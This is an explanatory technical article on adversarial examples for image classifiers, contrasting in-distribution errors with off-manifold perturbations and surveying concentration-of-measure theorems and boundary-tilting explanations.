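# In-distribution adversarial examples and off-manifold adversarial perturbations

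## What it means for a misclassified input to lie inside or outside the data distribution

An adversarial example is an input that someone has chosen to make a machine-learning classifier get it wrong, although its true label is clear. In the standard case, the input is a photograph with a faint pattern of noise added. For example, a classifier might label the altered photograph a loaf of bread when a person still sees a corgi. Christian Szegedy and colleagues demonstrated the effect in neural networks in 2013, and much of the research since then has studied perturbations of this sort. A smaller body of work, most of it begun between 2017 and 2021, studies mistakes on images that a camera could plausibly have taken, with no alteration needed. The two kinds of mistake differ in where the input lies relative to the data distribution, which is the probability distribution that produces the inputs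 a classifier has to handle.

### Classifiers and adversarial examples

A classifier is a function that takes an input x, such as an image's pixel values, and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. In *BAYES-TREX*, a method for inspecting classifiers, Booth, Zhou and colleagues (2021) write this function as f: X → Δ_K, where X is the set of possible inputs and Δ_K is the set of all ways to divide a total probability of 1 among K classes. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability. The classifier's confidence in a class is the probability it assigns to that class, whether or not that class is correct.

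What counts as high confidence depends on the network. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) reports that networks hardened against adversarial perturbations usually have 60 to 70% confidence when they correctly classify images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Ordinary networks often have 95% or more.

Under the usual definition, an adversarial example is made by adding a small change δ, of size at most ε, to an input x with label y so that the classifier gives x + δ a label other than y. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, for example, let no pixel change by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The limit is meant to keep the image looking the same to a person, but it does not constrain how likely the new image is, as Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) point out in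 *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) keeps the usual definition but notes that it is ambiguous which of the two points is adversarial, since each is a close neighbour of the other with a different prediction. Distance alone cannot settle this because it is symmetric. The data distribution can, if one point is an ordinary photograph and the other is an image no camera would produce.

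### Distribution, manifold and latent code

An image with d pixel values is a point in d-dimensional space, and the data distribution p(x) describes how often real inputs fall in each part of that space. Because pixel values are continuous, or nearly so, no single point has positive probability. p(x) is instead a density, and the probability of a small region around x is roughly p(x) times the region's volume. Densities are useful mainly for comparison, because their values depend on the units. For example, recording pixels from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 divides every density by 255^d. The support of the distribution is the region that contains all real inputs.

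Most points in pixel space look like static. Real images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, and the manifold hypothesis is that they lie on or near a surface of much lower dimension, called the data manifold. Stutz and colleagues built a dataset for which this is true by construction. Each image shows a letter in some font and has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. For a given letter and font, a few numbers for shift, shear, scale and rotation determine all 784.

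Nobody has such a recipe for photographs, so researchers substitute a generative model, which approximates the data distribution and can draw new inputs from it. Many of these models work from a latent code z, a short vector of random numbers that a learned function g turns into an image x = g(z). The images that g can produce form a surface, which serves as an approximate manifold. A small change to z gives another image on this surface, but a small change to individual pixels usually moves the image off it.

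### An example in the plane

Suppose every input is a point (x₁, x₂) in the plane, and all real inputs lie on the horizontal line x₂ = 0, which is the data manifold. The two classes are equally frequent. Inputs of the class "minus" are spread evenly from x₁ = −2 to −1, and those of the class "plus" from x₁ = 1 to 2. These two intervals are the support of the data distribution, and the density on each is 1/2 per unit of length.

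Suppose all real inputs lie on the line x₂ = 0, and a rule outputs "plus" whenever x₁ + 10·x₂ is positive and "minus" otherwise. On the line, the output depends only on the sign of x₁, so the rule makes no error on any real input and would score perfectly on a test set of real inputs of any size. But moving straight down from (1, 0) changes the output to "minus" just past x₂ = −0.1, where the sum reaches zero. Even (2, 0), the "plus" point furthest from the other class, flips after a step of little more than 0.2. These steps are small compared with the 2 units between (1, 0) and the nearest real "minus" input. No training input could have corrected the weight of 10, because x₂ is zero in all of them. Errors of this kind come from off-manifold adversarial perturbations, which are small changes that cause a mistake by moving an input away from the data manifold.

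The rule that answers "plus" when x₁ − 1.05 is positive has the opposite weakness. Its boundary is vertical, so changing x₂ never changes the answer. But even without any perturbation, it misclassifies the "plus" inputs with x₁ between 1 and 1.05, which make up 5% of their class and 2.5% of all inputs. The point (1.02, 0) is one of them, and the density there is as high as anywhere on the line. An attacker could also reach it from the correctly classified point (1.06, 0) with a step of 0.04, which is shorter than the step that changed the other rule's answer. A small perturbation can therefore end inside the distribution as easily as outside it.

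Real data are noisier than points on a line. Suppose measurement adds Gaussian noise to x₂, with standard deviation σ. The density is then positive at any height above or below the two stretches, so being outside the distribution is a matter of degree. With σ = 0.01, a point 0.1 off the line lies ten standard deviations out, where the density is e^(−50), or about 2 × 10^(−22), of its value on the line. Such an input will not occur in ordinary use. With σ = 0.1, the same point lies one standard deviation out, the density is still 61% of its value on the line, and the rule based on x₁ + 10·x₂ errs on about 7.5% of real inputs. The classifier and the step that fools it are the same in both cases, so whether the error lies inside the distribution depends on the data.

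### Manifold, density and typical set

An "in distribution" input can mean one that is close to the manifold, one that has high density, or one that is typical of samples from the distribution. These properties nearly coincide in the plane, with its two even stretches, so they are easy to confuse.

A point can lie on the manifold and still be improbable. The point (0, 0) is on the line, but it falls in the gap between the classes, where the density is zero. If one "plus" input in a thousand instead fell between 0 and 1 rather than between 1 and 2, (0.5, 0) would be a legitimate "plus" input with about a thousandth of the density at (1.5, 0). A rule that misclassified every point from 0 to 1 would then err on one real input in two thousand.

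Stutz and colleagues searched along a manifold for misclassified images and concluded that the images they found are "merely generalization errors", ordinary mistakes on new data, because they have non-zero probability under the data distribution. They also note that this type of search finds hard images irrespective of their likelihood. Both statements can be true, but non-zero probability is a weak requirement. A search that maximises the classifier's loss, limited only by distance, can end in a region of the manifold where real data are rare. Such a point is an on-manifold adversarial example, but it must meet the stricter requirement of non-negligible density to be an in-distribution adversarial example.

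A model can also learn the shape of the data manifold with less accuracy than it needs to learn the density of data on it. *When Scores Learn Geometry* (2025) is a theoretical analysis of the method behind diffusion models, which are generative models that turn noise into images by removing it step by step. It finds that a model can recover the manifold despite much larger errors than it can tolerate when recovering the density. Unless the learned function is very accurate, the model may produce samples that lie on the manifold but in arbitrary proportions. A generative model can therefore be fairly reliable for judging whether an input lies on the manifold but unreliable for judging how common it is.

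High density and typicality differ for a different reason, and only in many dimensions. In a d-dimensional Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1 in every direction, the density is highest at the centre and falls with the distance r as exp(−r²/2). The volume of a thin shell at distance r, however, grows as r^(d−1), and the product of density and volume peaks near r = √d. For d = 3,072, the number of pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image, nearly every draw lands within a few units of r = 55. The density there is about 10^667 times lower than at the centre, but draws almost never come near the centre because the region around it has so little volume. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a uniformly grey image at the centre, which has the highest density under this distribution but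 almost never resembles a sample from it.

The shell around r = √d is the typical set of this Gaussian. In general the quantity −log p(x) measures the information content of x, and its average over the distribution is the entropy H. In the version for a single input, x belongs to the typical set if

|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε

for a chosen tolerance ε. For the Gaussian this becomes ½·|d − r²| ≤ ε. A density that is too high rules a point out just as one that is too low does.

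Image models have similar dense regions. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) steered diffusion models towards high density and obtained blurry pictures and cartoon-like drawings, although the training data contained no cartoons. Ordinary sampling never returned images of such high density. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) describes cases like this as regions where the density is high but which are so thin that they contain negligible probability mass.

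The thin-shell picture also has limits. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) points out that the typical set is hard to define usefully beyond simple cases, such as distributions with independent components, and photographs are not a simple case. In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) trained a model to compute log-densities for small greyscale versions of pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and applied it to 50,000 test images. If photographs behaved like the Gaussian, these images would all have had nearly the same density, but the highest and lowest densities differed by a factor of about 10^14,000. Small objects on blank backgrounds had the highest densities, and heavily textured images had the lowest. Textured images still appear in the data because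 there are vastly more possible images of that kind, and this larger volume almost cancels the difference in density.

The same measurements are evidence against the data lying on a single low-dimensional manifold. The data varied in relatively few directions around the high-density images, but in nearly all 4,096 dimensions around the textured ones, even at fairly large scales. These estimates come from a learned model, and Guth and colleagues have no proof that they match the true density. But two models they trained on separate sets of 100,000 images gave nearly identical values, so the spread in those values is unlikely to be due to the choice of training images.

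A fixed density cut-off would be a poor way to decide which photographs are in distribution, since it could exclude common kinds of picture, such as a lawn or a brick wall, and admit a blank one. "Non-negligible density" makes sense only when an input is compared with real inputs of a similar kind, taking into account how much volume those inputs occupy.

### The label condition

An input is an adversarial example only if the classifier is wrong about it, and a perturbation can change what the right answer is. Stutz and colleagues illustrate this with a handwritten "5". Moving along the manifold of digit shapes, the lower curve gradually closes, and eventually the image is more a "6" than a "5". A classifier that switches its answer at that point is correct, and the search has found no error. In pixel space, researchers rely on the small size of the perturbation to preserve the label. Along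 the manifold there is no comparable notion of looking the same, so Stutz and colleagues state the condition through the true distribution instead. By their Definition 1, a perturbed version x̃ of an input with label y is an on-manifold adversarial example if

f(x̃) ≠ y, but p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other class y′.

Here f(x̃) is the label that the classifier gives, and p(y | x̃) is the probability that a real input at x̃ has the label y. The classifier is right if it gives the most probable label at x̃, whatever label any one image has. Suppose the search starts from a "5" and arrives at a shape that is a "6" in 70% of real cases and a "5" in 30%. The answer "6" is then right, even though the starting image was a "5", and it would be wrong if the percentages were reversed. If a writer meant that shape as a "5", a test set would count the answer "6" as an error, but the digit would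 still fail the condition, because most people who draw that shape mean a "6".

Allowing adversarial perturbations to change an input's true label can distort conclusions about robustness. Tsipras and colleagues constructed a dataset on which, they argued, no classifier can be both accurate and robust. Stutz and colleagues object that the adversary in that argument may change the true label. A classifier that kept its answer after such a change would count as robust but give the wrong label, so the conflict with accuracy would follow from the definition of robustness.

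In the plane, moving from (2, 0) to (−2, 0) correctly changes the answer of both rules. The true label at (1, −0.11) is harder to define. Without noise, no real input ever occurs there, so the probability of "plus" is zero divided by zero. Adding the vertical noise solves the problem, since every real input with x₁ = 1 is then a "plus" whatever its height. For a perturbed photograph, we take the true label to be what a person sees in it. Definition 1 covers only on-manifold examples, and off the manifold the true label depends on a convention of this kind, though usually an uncontroversial one.

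The true distribution of photographs is unknown, so in practice researchers use a generative model in its place. Stutz and colleagues train a separate model for each class and treat everything that the model of fives produces as a "5". *Sampling Prediction-Matching Examples in Neural Networks* (2020), an early paper to use the phrase "in-distribution adversarial examples", proposes leaving one class out of the generating distribution, so that any example the classifier confidently assigns to that class must be misclassified. Both methods fail when the generator produces an image of the wrong class, such as a "5" that any reader would take for a "6".

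Terms vary between authors, and two are easy to misread. In *Better the Devil you Know* (2019), an "out-of-distribution adversarial example" comes from an attack that starts with an input outside the distribution, not from a real photograph that a perturbation has pushed off the manifold. The classifier may have no correct answer for such a starting input. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, a "perceptual manifold" is the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a given class with confidence above a threshold, typically 90%. That set depends on the network and need not resemble the data manifold.

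### What the difference means for an inspector

Someone inspecting a classifier before it goes into use wants to know how often it will fail and under what circumstances. Over 10,000 ordinary inputs from the noiseless plane, the rule with its threshold at 1.05 will make about 250 errors without anyone trying to cause them, while the rule based on x₁ + 10·x₂ will make none. Madan and colleagues call in-distribution adversarial examples highly concerning because they require no malicious agent to engineer a perturbation. Booth and colleagues point out that an image perturbed until a classifier is evenly split between "corgi" and "bread" is extremely unlikely in realistic situations, so it gives little insight into how the classifier typically behaves.

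Off-manifold errors normally occur when someone constructs the input, but they can also occur when the data change, for example because a sensor wears out or a new camera is used. In the example in the plane, raising the noise from 0.01 to 0.1 made a flawless rule fail on 7.5% of inputs. Both kinds of error matter for a spam filter, because some of its users profit from its mistakes. In-distribution errors are the more pressing concern for a classifier that sorts microscope images in a closed laboratory.

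The two errors also need different fixes. More labelled inputs between 1 and 1.05 would move the misplaced threshold, but more real data would not reduce the weight of 10 on x₂, because all real data lies on the line. Reducing that weight requires training inputs off the line or a constraint on the weights.

A single in-distribution error is not enough to determine a classifier's failure rate, which is the total probability of the error set, all the inputs it labels wrongly. The density at (1.02, 0) is the same whether the misclassified stretch around it is 0.05 long or a thousand times shorter. A search can show that errors exist among plausible inputs, but estimating their frequency requires random sampling from the distribution.

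When examining a misclassified photograph, the hardest step is often determining whether it lies inside or outside the data distribution. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) uses artificial images generated by a controlled process, so it can state with certainty that ordinary adversarial examples lie off the data manifold. The paper acknowledges that this remains open to debate for natural images.

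## Proofs that a small error rate puts errors close to most inputs

Researchers who construct the data distribution can check whether an error lies inside it. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues did this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), using two spheres, one inside the other. They trained a network that made no mistakes on 20 million random inputs, then found errors on the spheres, a short distance from typical inputs. They also proved that any classifier with a small but non-zero error rate on this dataset must have errors close to most inputs. Whether the same holds for photographs depends on how they are spread through pixel space, and measurements so far suggest that this kind of geometry explains only part of the problem.

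### The two-sphere dataset

The inputs are points in 500-dimensional space. Half lie on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre, and each sphere is one class. All points on a given sphere are equally likely. The true label depends only on an input's distance from the centre, so a rule that puts the threshold at a distance of 1.15 classifies every input correctly.

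Gilmer and colleagues compare the error rate μ(E), which is the probability that a random input falls in the error set E, with d(E), the average straight-line distance from a random input to the nearest point of E. Adversarial examples are surprising because μ(E) and d(E) can both be small.

To look for errors, they start from a random input and take up to 1,000 small steps, each in a direction that increases the classifier's loss. After every step they rescale the point to its original length, so it stays on its sphere and keeps its true label. Because the density is the same everywhere on the sphere, any error they find this way is an in-distribution adversarial example.

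They used this attack on a ReLU neural network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million distinct points. The network made no errors on 10 million random points from each sphere, but the attack still found some. On the inner sphere, the mean distance from a random point to the error found was 0.18. For comparison, the other class is 0.3 away, and the closest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart. The attack may miss the nearest error, so the mean distance to the nearest error could be smaller than 0.18.

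These errors together cover such a small part of the sphere that random sampling would almost never find one, so they matter in practice only if someone searches for them.

The errors are hard to see in a two-dimensional slice along two random directions, where the network's boundary is close to a perfect circle midway between the spheres. But in a slice through two of the worst errors, the network gets the entire outer circle wrong. In spaces of fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors after training, although there may still have been some. At 100 dimensions, the mean distance settled at about 0.7.

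### Why a small error set is close to most points

Theorem 5.1 of the paper gives an upper limit on d(E), the average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error, for any classifier with a given error rate on that sphere. The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality, a type of theorem about which shapes have the smallest boundary or neighbourhood for their size. On a sphere, that shape is a cap, the part that a flat cut slices off. A cap is therefore the error set of a given size that is furthest from the rest of the sphere on average, so the average distance to a cap gives the upper limit.

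In three dimensions, a cap with 1% of the surface of a sphere of radius 1 is a small patch around the pole, with its edge 98% of the way from the centre to the pole. In 500 dimensions the edge is much lower. The squares of a point's 500 coordinates must add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√500, or 0.045, in size. Each coordinate of a random point approximately follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and this standard deviation. About 95% of the sphere therefore lies within 0.09 of the equator, whichever direction we choose as the pole. A cap with 1% of the sphere starts 2.33 standard deviations above the equator, at a height of only 0.10.

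For a cap with error rate μ, the height of the edge is Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. A random point lies near the equator, about as often above it as below, so its average distance to the cap is close to the height of the edge. This gives

d(E) ≤ approximately Φ⁻¹(1 − μ(E))/√n.

Gilmer and colleagues checked the approximation by sampling a million points and measuring their distances to actual caps, and the two agreed closely.

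For n = 500, the limit on the distance is about 0.10 at an error rate of 1% and about 0.23 at an error rate of 10⁻⁷. Reducing the error rate by a factor of 100,000 therefore little more than doubles the limit. The ReLU network's distance of 0.18 is below 0.23, so if its true error rate is 10⁻⁷ or lower, its errors are somewhat closer than the theorem requires.

Less accurate networks came closer to the limit. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, with training sets ranging from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply, and measured them at several stages of training. The largest had eight layers and 29 million parameters. For all three designs, whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the distance to the nearest error was close to the largest possible for that rate. A few networks appeared to slightly exceed the limit, which Gilmer and colleagues attribute to measurement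 noise and to attacks that missed the nearest error.

On this dataset, then, the only way to move errors substantially further from most inputs is to reduce the error rate. Gilmer and colleagues also conclude that adversarial examples are no different from other errors, since most errors are close to a correctly classified input. A detector based on likelihood would fail completely here, because every point on a sphere has the same density.

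The theorem about spheres is one case of a general phenomenon called concentration of measure. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) explains that in many high-dimensional distributions, the points within a distance ε of any set of positive probability make up almost the whole distribution, and the remainder shrinks roughly as exp(−nε²).

### How wrong coefficients can cancel

The theorem does not explain how a network can have such a tiny error rate without reaching zero. Gilmer and colleagues studied this with a simpler network whose single hidden layer squares its inputs. After a rotation of the coordinates, its decision depends on the sum

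α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀²,

where z is the rotated input and the α's are coefficients set by training. The network assigns a point to the inner sphere if the sum is below 1 and to the outer sphere if it is above 1. It is perfect exactly when every coefficient lies between 1/1.3², or about 0.59, and 1. If α₁ were 1.1, for example, the point of the inner sphere on the first axis would score 1.1, and the network would place it on the outer sphere.

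All 500 coefficients ended up in the correct range with unlimited training data, but many did not with a million training points. The paper's text reports 325 wrong coefficients (65%) and an estimated error rate of about 10⁻²⁰, while a figure caption gives 394 and 10⁻¹¹. At either error rate, the network would almost never fail on a random input.

The error rate stays low because the wrong coefficients cancel out. A random point on the inner sphere can be written as zᵢ = uᵢ/‖u‖, where the uᵢ are independent standard normal numbers. The network misclassifies it when the sum of (αᵢ − 1)uᵢ² is positive. With many dimensions, this sum is approximately normal, with mean m = Σ(αᵢ − 1) and variance s² = 2Σ(αᵢ − 1)². The calculation in the paper's Appendix D then gives

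error rate on the inner sphere ≈ 1 − Φ(−m/s),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

Suppose that 250 coefficients are 1.1 and the other 250 are 0.5, so all of them are wrong. Then m = −100 and s is about 11.4, and the formula gives an error rate of about 10⁻¹⁸ on the inner sphere and 10⁻¹⁹ on the outer sphere. The normal approximation is poor this far into the tail, and the exact rates are lower still. Errors are still close to a typical inner point, which has half its squared length in each group of coordinates and scores 0.8. Moving it about 0.36 along the sphere raises the first group's share to 83%, and the score then passes 1.

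More training does not necessarily remove such errors. In another experiment, Gilmer and colleagues started the network with all its coefficients in the correct range. As training continued, the average loss fell but the worst-case loss rose, and within 1,000 steps the attack could find errors again. Higher confidence on typical points reduced the average loss, even when it pushed some coefficients out of range.

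*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) uses the same two spheres to examine a classifier that does not use 10 of the 500 coordinates. The classifier compares the length of the other 490 with a threshold. Its test accuracy is nearly 100%, because the unused coordinates usually contribute little to the length. But any point on the outer sphere can be moved along that sphere until the unused coordinates account for enough of its length that the classifier assigns it to the inner sphere.

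Jacobsen and colleagues also start from points on the inner sphere and increase only the hidden coordinates until the points reach the outer sphere. This changes the true label but not the classifier's answer. Both attacks end at outer points that the classifier misclassifies as inner. An attack that searches only for changes in the classifier's answer would find these errors when it starts from the outer sphere but miss them when it starts from the inner one.

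### Theorems for other distributions

Other researchers have looked for weaker assumptions than a uniform density on a sphere. *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) considers images whose n pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so that every image is a point in an n-dimensional cube. It assumes that the density of each class has a finite maximum U, which would be 1 if the class were spread evenly over the whole cube, and that the classifier assigns no more than half of the cube to the class in question.

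Their argument resembles the one for the sphere. Everything outside the region the classifier gives to the class fills at least half of the cube, so the points within a distance ε of it fill nearly all of the cube. Only a tiny volume of "safe" points remains, and the class can have at most U times that volume of its probability there. With a misprint in the exponent corrected by Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, the result is that a random member of the class is misclassified, or can be pushed into another class by a change of size at most ε, with probability at least

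1 − U·exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

For an evenly spread class and ε = 1, this is more than 99%, even though opposite corners of the cube are √n apart.

The bound is useful only when U is small enough. At ε = 10, the perturbation size in the paper's example pictures, U must be below about 10¹³⁸. A class of 32 × 32 colour images spread evenly over half the range of each pixel value would have U = 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵. The two spheres have no volume, so U is infinite and the theorem does not apply, which is why a perfect and robust classifier can exist for them. Shafahi and colleagues themselves conclude that the main cause of vulnerability is the data distribution, not the number of dimensions.

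Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that images come from a generative model g whose latent code z consists of d independent standard normal numbers. They also assume that g is smooth, so a small change to z makes only a small change to the image. In the simplest version, the image changes by at most L times the change in z. The isoperimetric inequality for the normal distribution implies that most codes are a short step from a code whose image the classifier labels differently. If no class has more than half the images, at least 80% of images are within 2L of one that the classifier labels differently. If L is 1 and images are scaled so that a typical one has norm about √d, that distance is a fifth of the typical norm for d = 100 and a fiftieth for d = 10,000.

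The theorem for the two spheres requires an error rate above zero, but these two results also cover perfect classifiers because they count every change of answer within the permitted distance, including correct ones. People also sort images into classes, so the result of Fawzi and colleagues would apply to them too. The researchers therefore conclude that if people withstand small changes to images, natural images cannot come from a very smooth generator with a very high-dimensional latent code.

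Fawzi and colleagues also compare errors on the manifold with errors anywhere in pixel space. Their in-distribution robustness, r_in, is the distance from an image to the nearest image that the generator can produce and that the classifier labels differently. Despite its name, this measure includes all on-manifold examples, even very improbable ones. Unconstrained robustness, r_unc, is the distance to the nearest image with a different label, whether or not the generator can produce it. It is at most r_in and can be much smaller.

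They prove that a large gap between the two is avoidable. Any classifier can be modified to first replace each input with the closest image the generator can produce, and then classify that image. Its answers on generated images stay the same. If an attacker changes the answer by moving a generated image x to a point x′, the replacement for x′ is at least as close to x′ as x is, so its distance from x is at most twice the distance from x to x′. But the replacement is a generated image with a different label, so it is at least r_in away from x. The attacker must therefore have moved the image by at least r_in/2.

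In practice the gap was often much larger than a factor of two. Fawzi and colleagues measured both distances with generators trained on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10. The table gives the change that was enough to alter the classification of the most vulnerable quarter of images, as a percentage of a typical image's size. One CIFAR-10 network had adversarial training, meaning it was trained on adversarial examples with their correct labels.

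| Data and network | Test error | On the manifold | Anywhere in pixel space | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, LeNet | 11% | 3.3% | 0.39% | 8.5 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 4.8% | 3.1% | 1.1% | 2.8 |
| SVHN, ResNet-101 | 4.2% | 3.1% | 1.4% | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 5.5% | 0.48% | 0.023% | 21 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 3.9% | 0.59% | 0.020% | 30 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet with adversarial training | 16% | 0.83% | 0.20% | 4 |

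The theoretical limit was 36% for SVHN and 10% for CIFAR-10, far above every measured value. Even on the manifold, the networks changed their answers after much smaller perturbations than the geometry made unavoidable. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary networks were 20 to 30 times more fragile in pixel space than on the manifold, a gap that no theorem about the data implies. Adversarial training removed most of that extra fragility but had much less effect on the manifold. *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020) generated each class separately and found a similar pattern, with robustness within the distribution much higher than robustness to arbitrary changes, and closer to the theoretical limit. Both comparisons use generated images, so they depend on how well the generators match real ones.

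### How far the argument applies to real images

Gilmer and colleagues tested their explanation on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. If a result like Theorem 5.1 held there, every error set with a probability of 1% would be close to most digits. They looked for a counterexample by cutting pixel space with a flat surface so that 1% of the digits lay on one side. All directions for such a cut are equivalent on the sphere, but the direction matters on MNIST because the digits vary much more in a few directions than in most others. A cut perpendicular to the direction of greatest variation gave an error set with μ = 1% and a mean distance of 6.59.

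A standard convolutional network had an error rate of 0.7%, and the mean distance from an input to the nearest error was 1.3. An adversarially trained network by Madry and colleagues had twice the error rate, 1.4%, but its estimated mean distance was almost four times as large, at 5.0. That estimate is probably somewhat high, since attacks do not always find the nearest error. Even so, the error rate alone does not explain the standard network's fragility.

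No trained network produced the constructed error set, so it does not show that a network could learn to have its errors so far away. The MNIST distances also differ from those on the spheres because they are measured to the nearest error anywhere in pixel space. Many of the standard network's closest errors may lie off the data manifold, where the theorem about errors on the sphere does not apply.

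In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) turned the test into a general method. For a given error rate and perturbation size, they look for the error set that the fewest images can reach. Checking every possible set is impossible, so they search only sets built from simple shapes. When the limit is on the change to each pixel, they cover the dense clusters of images with boxes and treat everything outside the boxes as the error set. They then count how many test images lie in this set or within reach of it. As the number of boxes and the amount of data grow, the best result converges to the true minimum.

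They compared their sets with Madry and colleagues' networks at similar error rates. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, attacks on the trained network succeeded for 10.7% of images, and 8.3% of images were within that distance of the constructed set. The network was therefore already close to the best robustness the data seemed to allow. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 53% and 29%. A better search could only lower the 29%, apart from sampling error, so concentration could explain at most a little over half of the successful attacks. The rest must come from something else, such as the network or its training.

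The difference was larger when the limit was on the total size of the change. On MNIST, attacks succeeded on 20% of images for one of the most robust networks of the time, compared with 2.1% for a constructed set with nearly the same error rate. The networks in these comparisons date from 2018 and 2019, and the constructed sets again show only what the data permit.

MNIST and CIFAR-10 images are very small, and the theorems predict that vulnerability grows with the number of dimensions. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested this in 2026 with photographs of vegetable seeds and of food, and a set of AI-generated images, shrinking the same pictures to different resolutions. They first checked whether each class was spread widely enough for the bound of Shafahi and colleagues to apply. To estimate a class's volume, they enclosed its images in the smallest box aligned with the images' main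 directions of variation. The volume was about e^(−λn), with λ averaging 0.80 for the seed photographs at 32 × 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 × 96.

The classes were far too compact for the bound to be useful. At λ = 0.80, it would be informative only for perturbations that changed a typical pixel by about half the range from black to white, which is far more than attacks need. The volumes are uncertain because a class of seeds had only 300 original photographs. To fill enough dimensions, the researchers rotated, cropped and filtered the originals to make at least 30,000 images per class, which may make a class look more compact than it is. But the bound is so far from useful that moderate errors in the volumes would not change the conclusion.

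Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues cite a theorem by Pal and colleagues that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class occupies an exponentially small volume. This condition is not sufficient, since two such classes may still be close together. Pal and colleagues also give a sufficient condition, which requires the classes to be well separated, but nobody has a practical way to check it for natural images.

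Attacks became easier at higher resolution, even though the bound did not apply. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks, including some with defences, and measured the mean squared change per pixel needed to fool them on 90% of images. For the seed photographs, increasing the resolution from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 reduced this change about 10-fold for a classifier built on CLIP, a large pretrained image model, and about 30-fold for an adversarially trained EfficientNet. If distances shrank as they do on the sphere at a fixed error rate, the reduction would be 39-fold, matching the increase in the number of pixels. The trend therefore resembles the one that concentration predicts, although the data do not meet the assumptions of the proofs. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from how the data are spread or from the design of the networks.

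Some theory supports the second possibility. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) uses an isoperimetric inequality for rotations to prove that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples. Because these networks are untrained, their adversarial examples cannot come from errors in fitting a dataset.

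## Geometric explanations of why small perturbations leave the data manifold

Fawzi and colleagues found ordinary CIFAR-10 networks much more fragile in pixel space than on the data manifold, a gap that concentration of measure does not explain. A common explanation is that training corrects mistakes on real inputs, so it constrains how a classifier's output changes along the manifold but hardly constrains how it changes in directions in which the data never vary. Researchers disagree about what classifiers do in those directions, and some explain adversarial examples without referring to a data manifold.

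### Directions that training leaves alone

Suppose that an input has 701 coordinates and that real inputs vary in only one of them, t. The other 700, u₁ to u₇₀₀, are zero in every real input. A linear classifier computes the score

s = t + 0.1·(u₁ + u₂ + … + u₇₀₀)

and answers "plus" if s is positive. For the input at t = 1, the decision boundary, where the answer changes, is 1 unit away along the manifold. The shortest path in any direction is the score divided by the length of the weight vector:

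1/√(1² + 700·0.1²) = 1/√8 ≈ 0.35.

This path moves the input 0.125 along the manifold and 0.0125 in each of the 700 unused directions, for a total distance of 0.33 off the manifold. The weight on each unused direction is a tenth of the weight on t, but together these directions produce seven eighths of the change in score. A random step of the same length would typically change the score by about 0.04, because the contributions from different directions mostly cancel.

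As in the earlier example in the plane, no training input can correct these weights, so gradient descent leaves them at their random initial values. Adding weight decay, which reduces every weight slightly at each step, would gradually shrink them toward zero.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, describe such a boundary as tilted. Without the unused weights, it would be perpendicular to the manifold. The weights of 0.1 tilt it by about 69 degrees, which brings it closer to every real input without changing any answers. If the data vary slightly in the tilting direction, a few answers do change. In their example with normally distributed data, the variance in that direction is a millionth of the variance in the main one. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the answer for only 0.2% of inputs, but it cuts the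 typical distance to the boundary to about a sixth.

Tanay and Griffin tested the idea on handwritten 3s and 7s with support vector machines (SVMs), linear classifiers that separate two classes by as wide a margin as possible. They measured the tilt of the SVM's boundary relative to that of a simple classifier that picks the class with the closer average image. The tilt was about 4 degrees with a strong penalty on large weights and about 83 degrees with a very weak one. With the very weak penalty, the SVM overfitted, and its training error approached zero while its test error rose. Its weights were largest in directions in which digits vary little, and the perturbations that fooled it were faint and looked like noise. Tanay and Griffin suggest that deep networks have adversarial examples for the same reason.

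However, the SVMs never tilted along directions in which the digits do not vary at all. Tanay and Griffin argue that this is because overfitting requires some variance. The algebra of SVMs also guarantees this result, because the weight vector is a combination of training images in which constant directions cancel out. This guarantee does not extend to neural networks that start from random weights.

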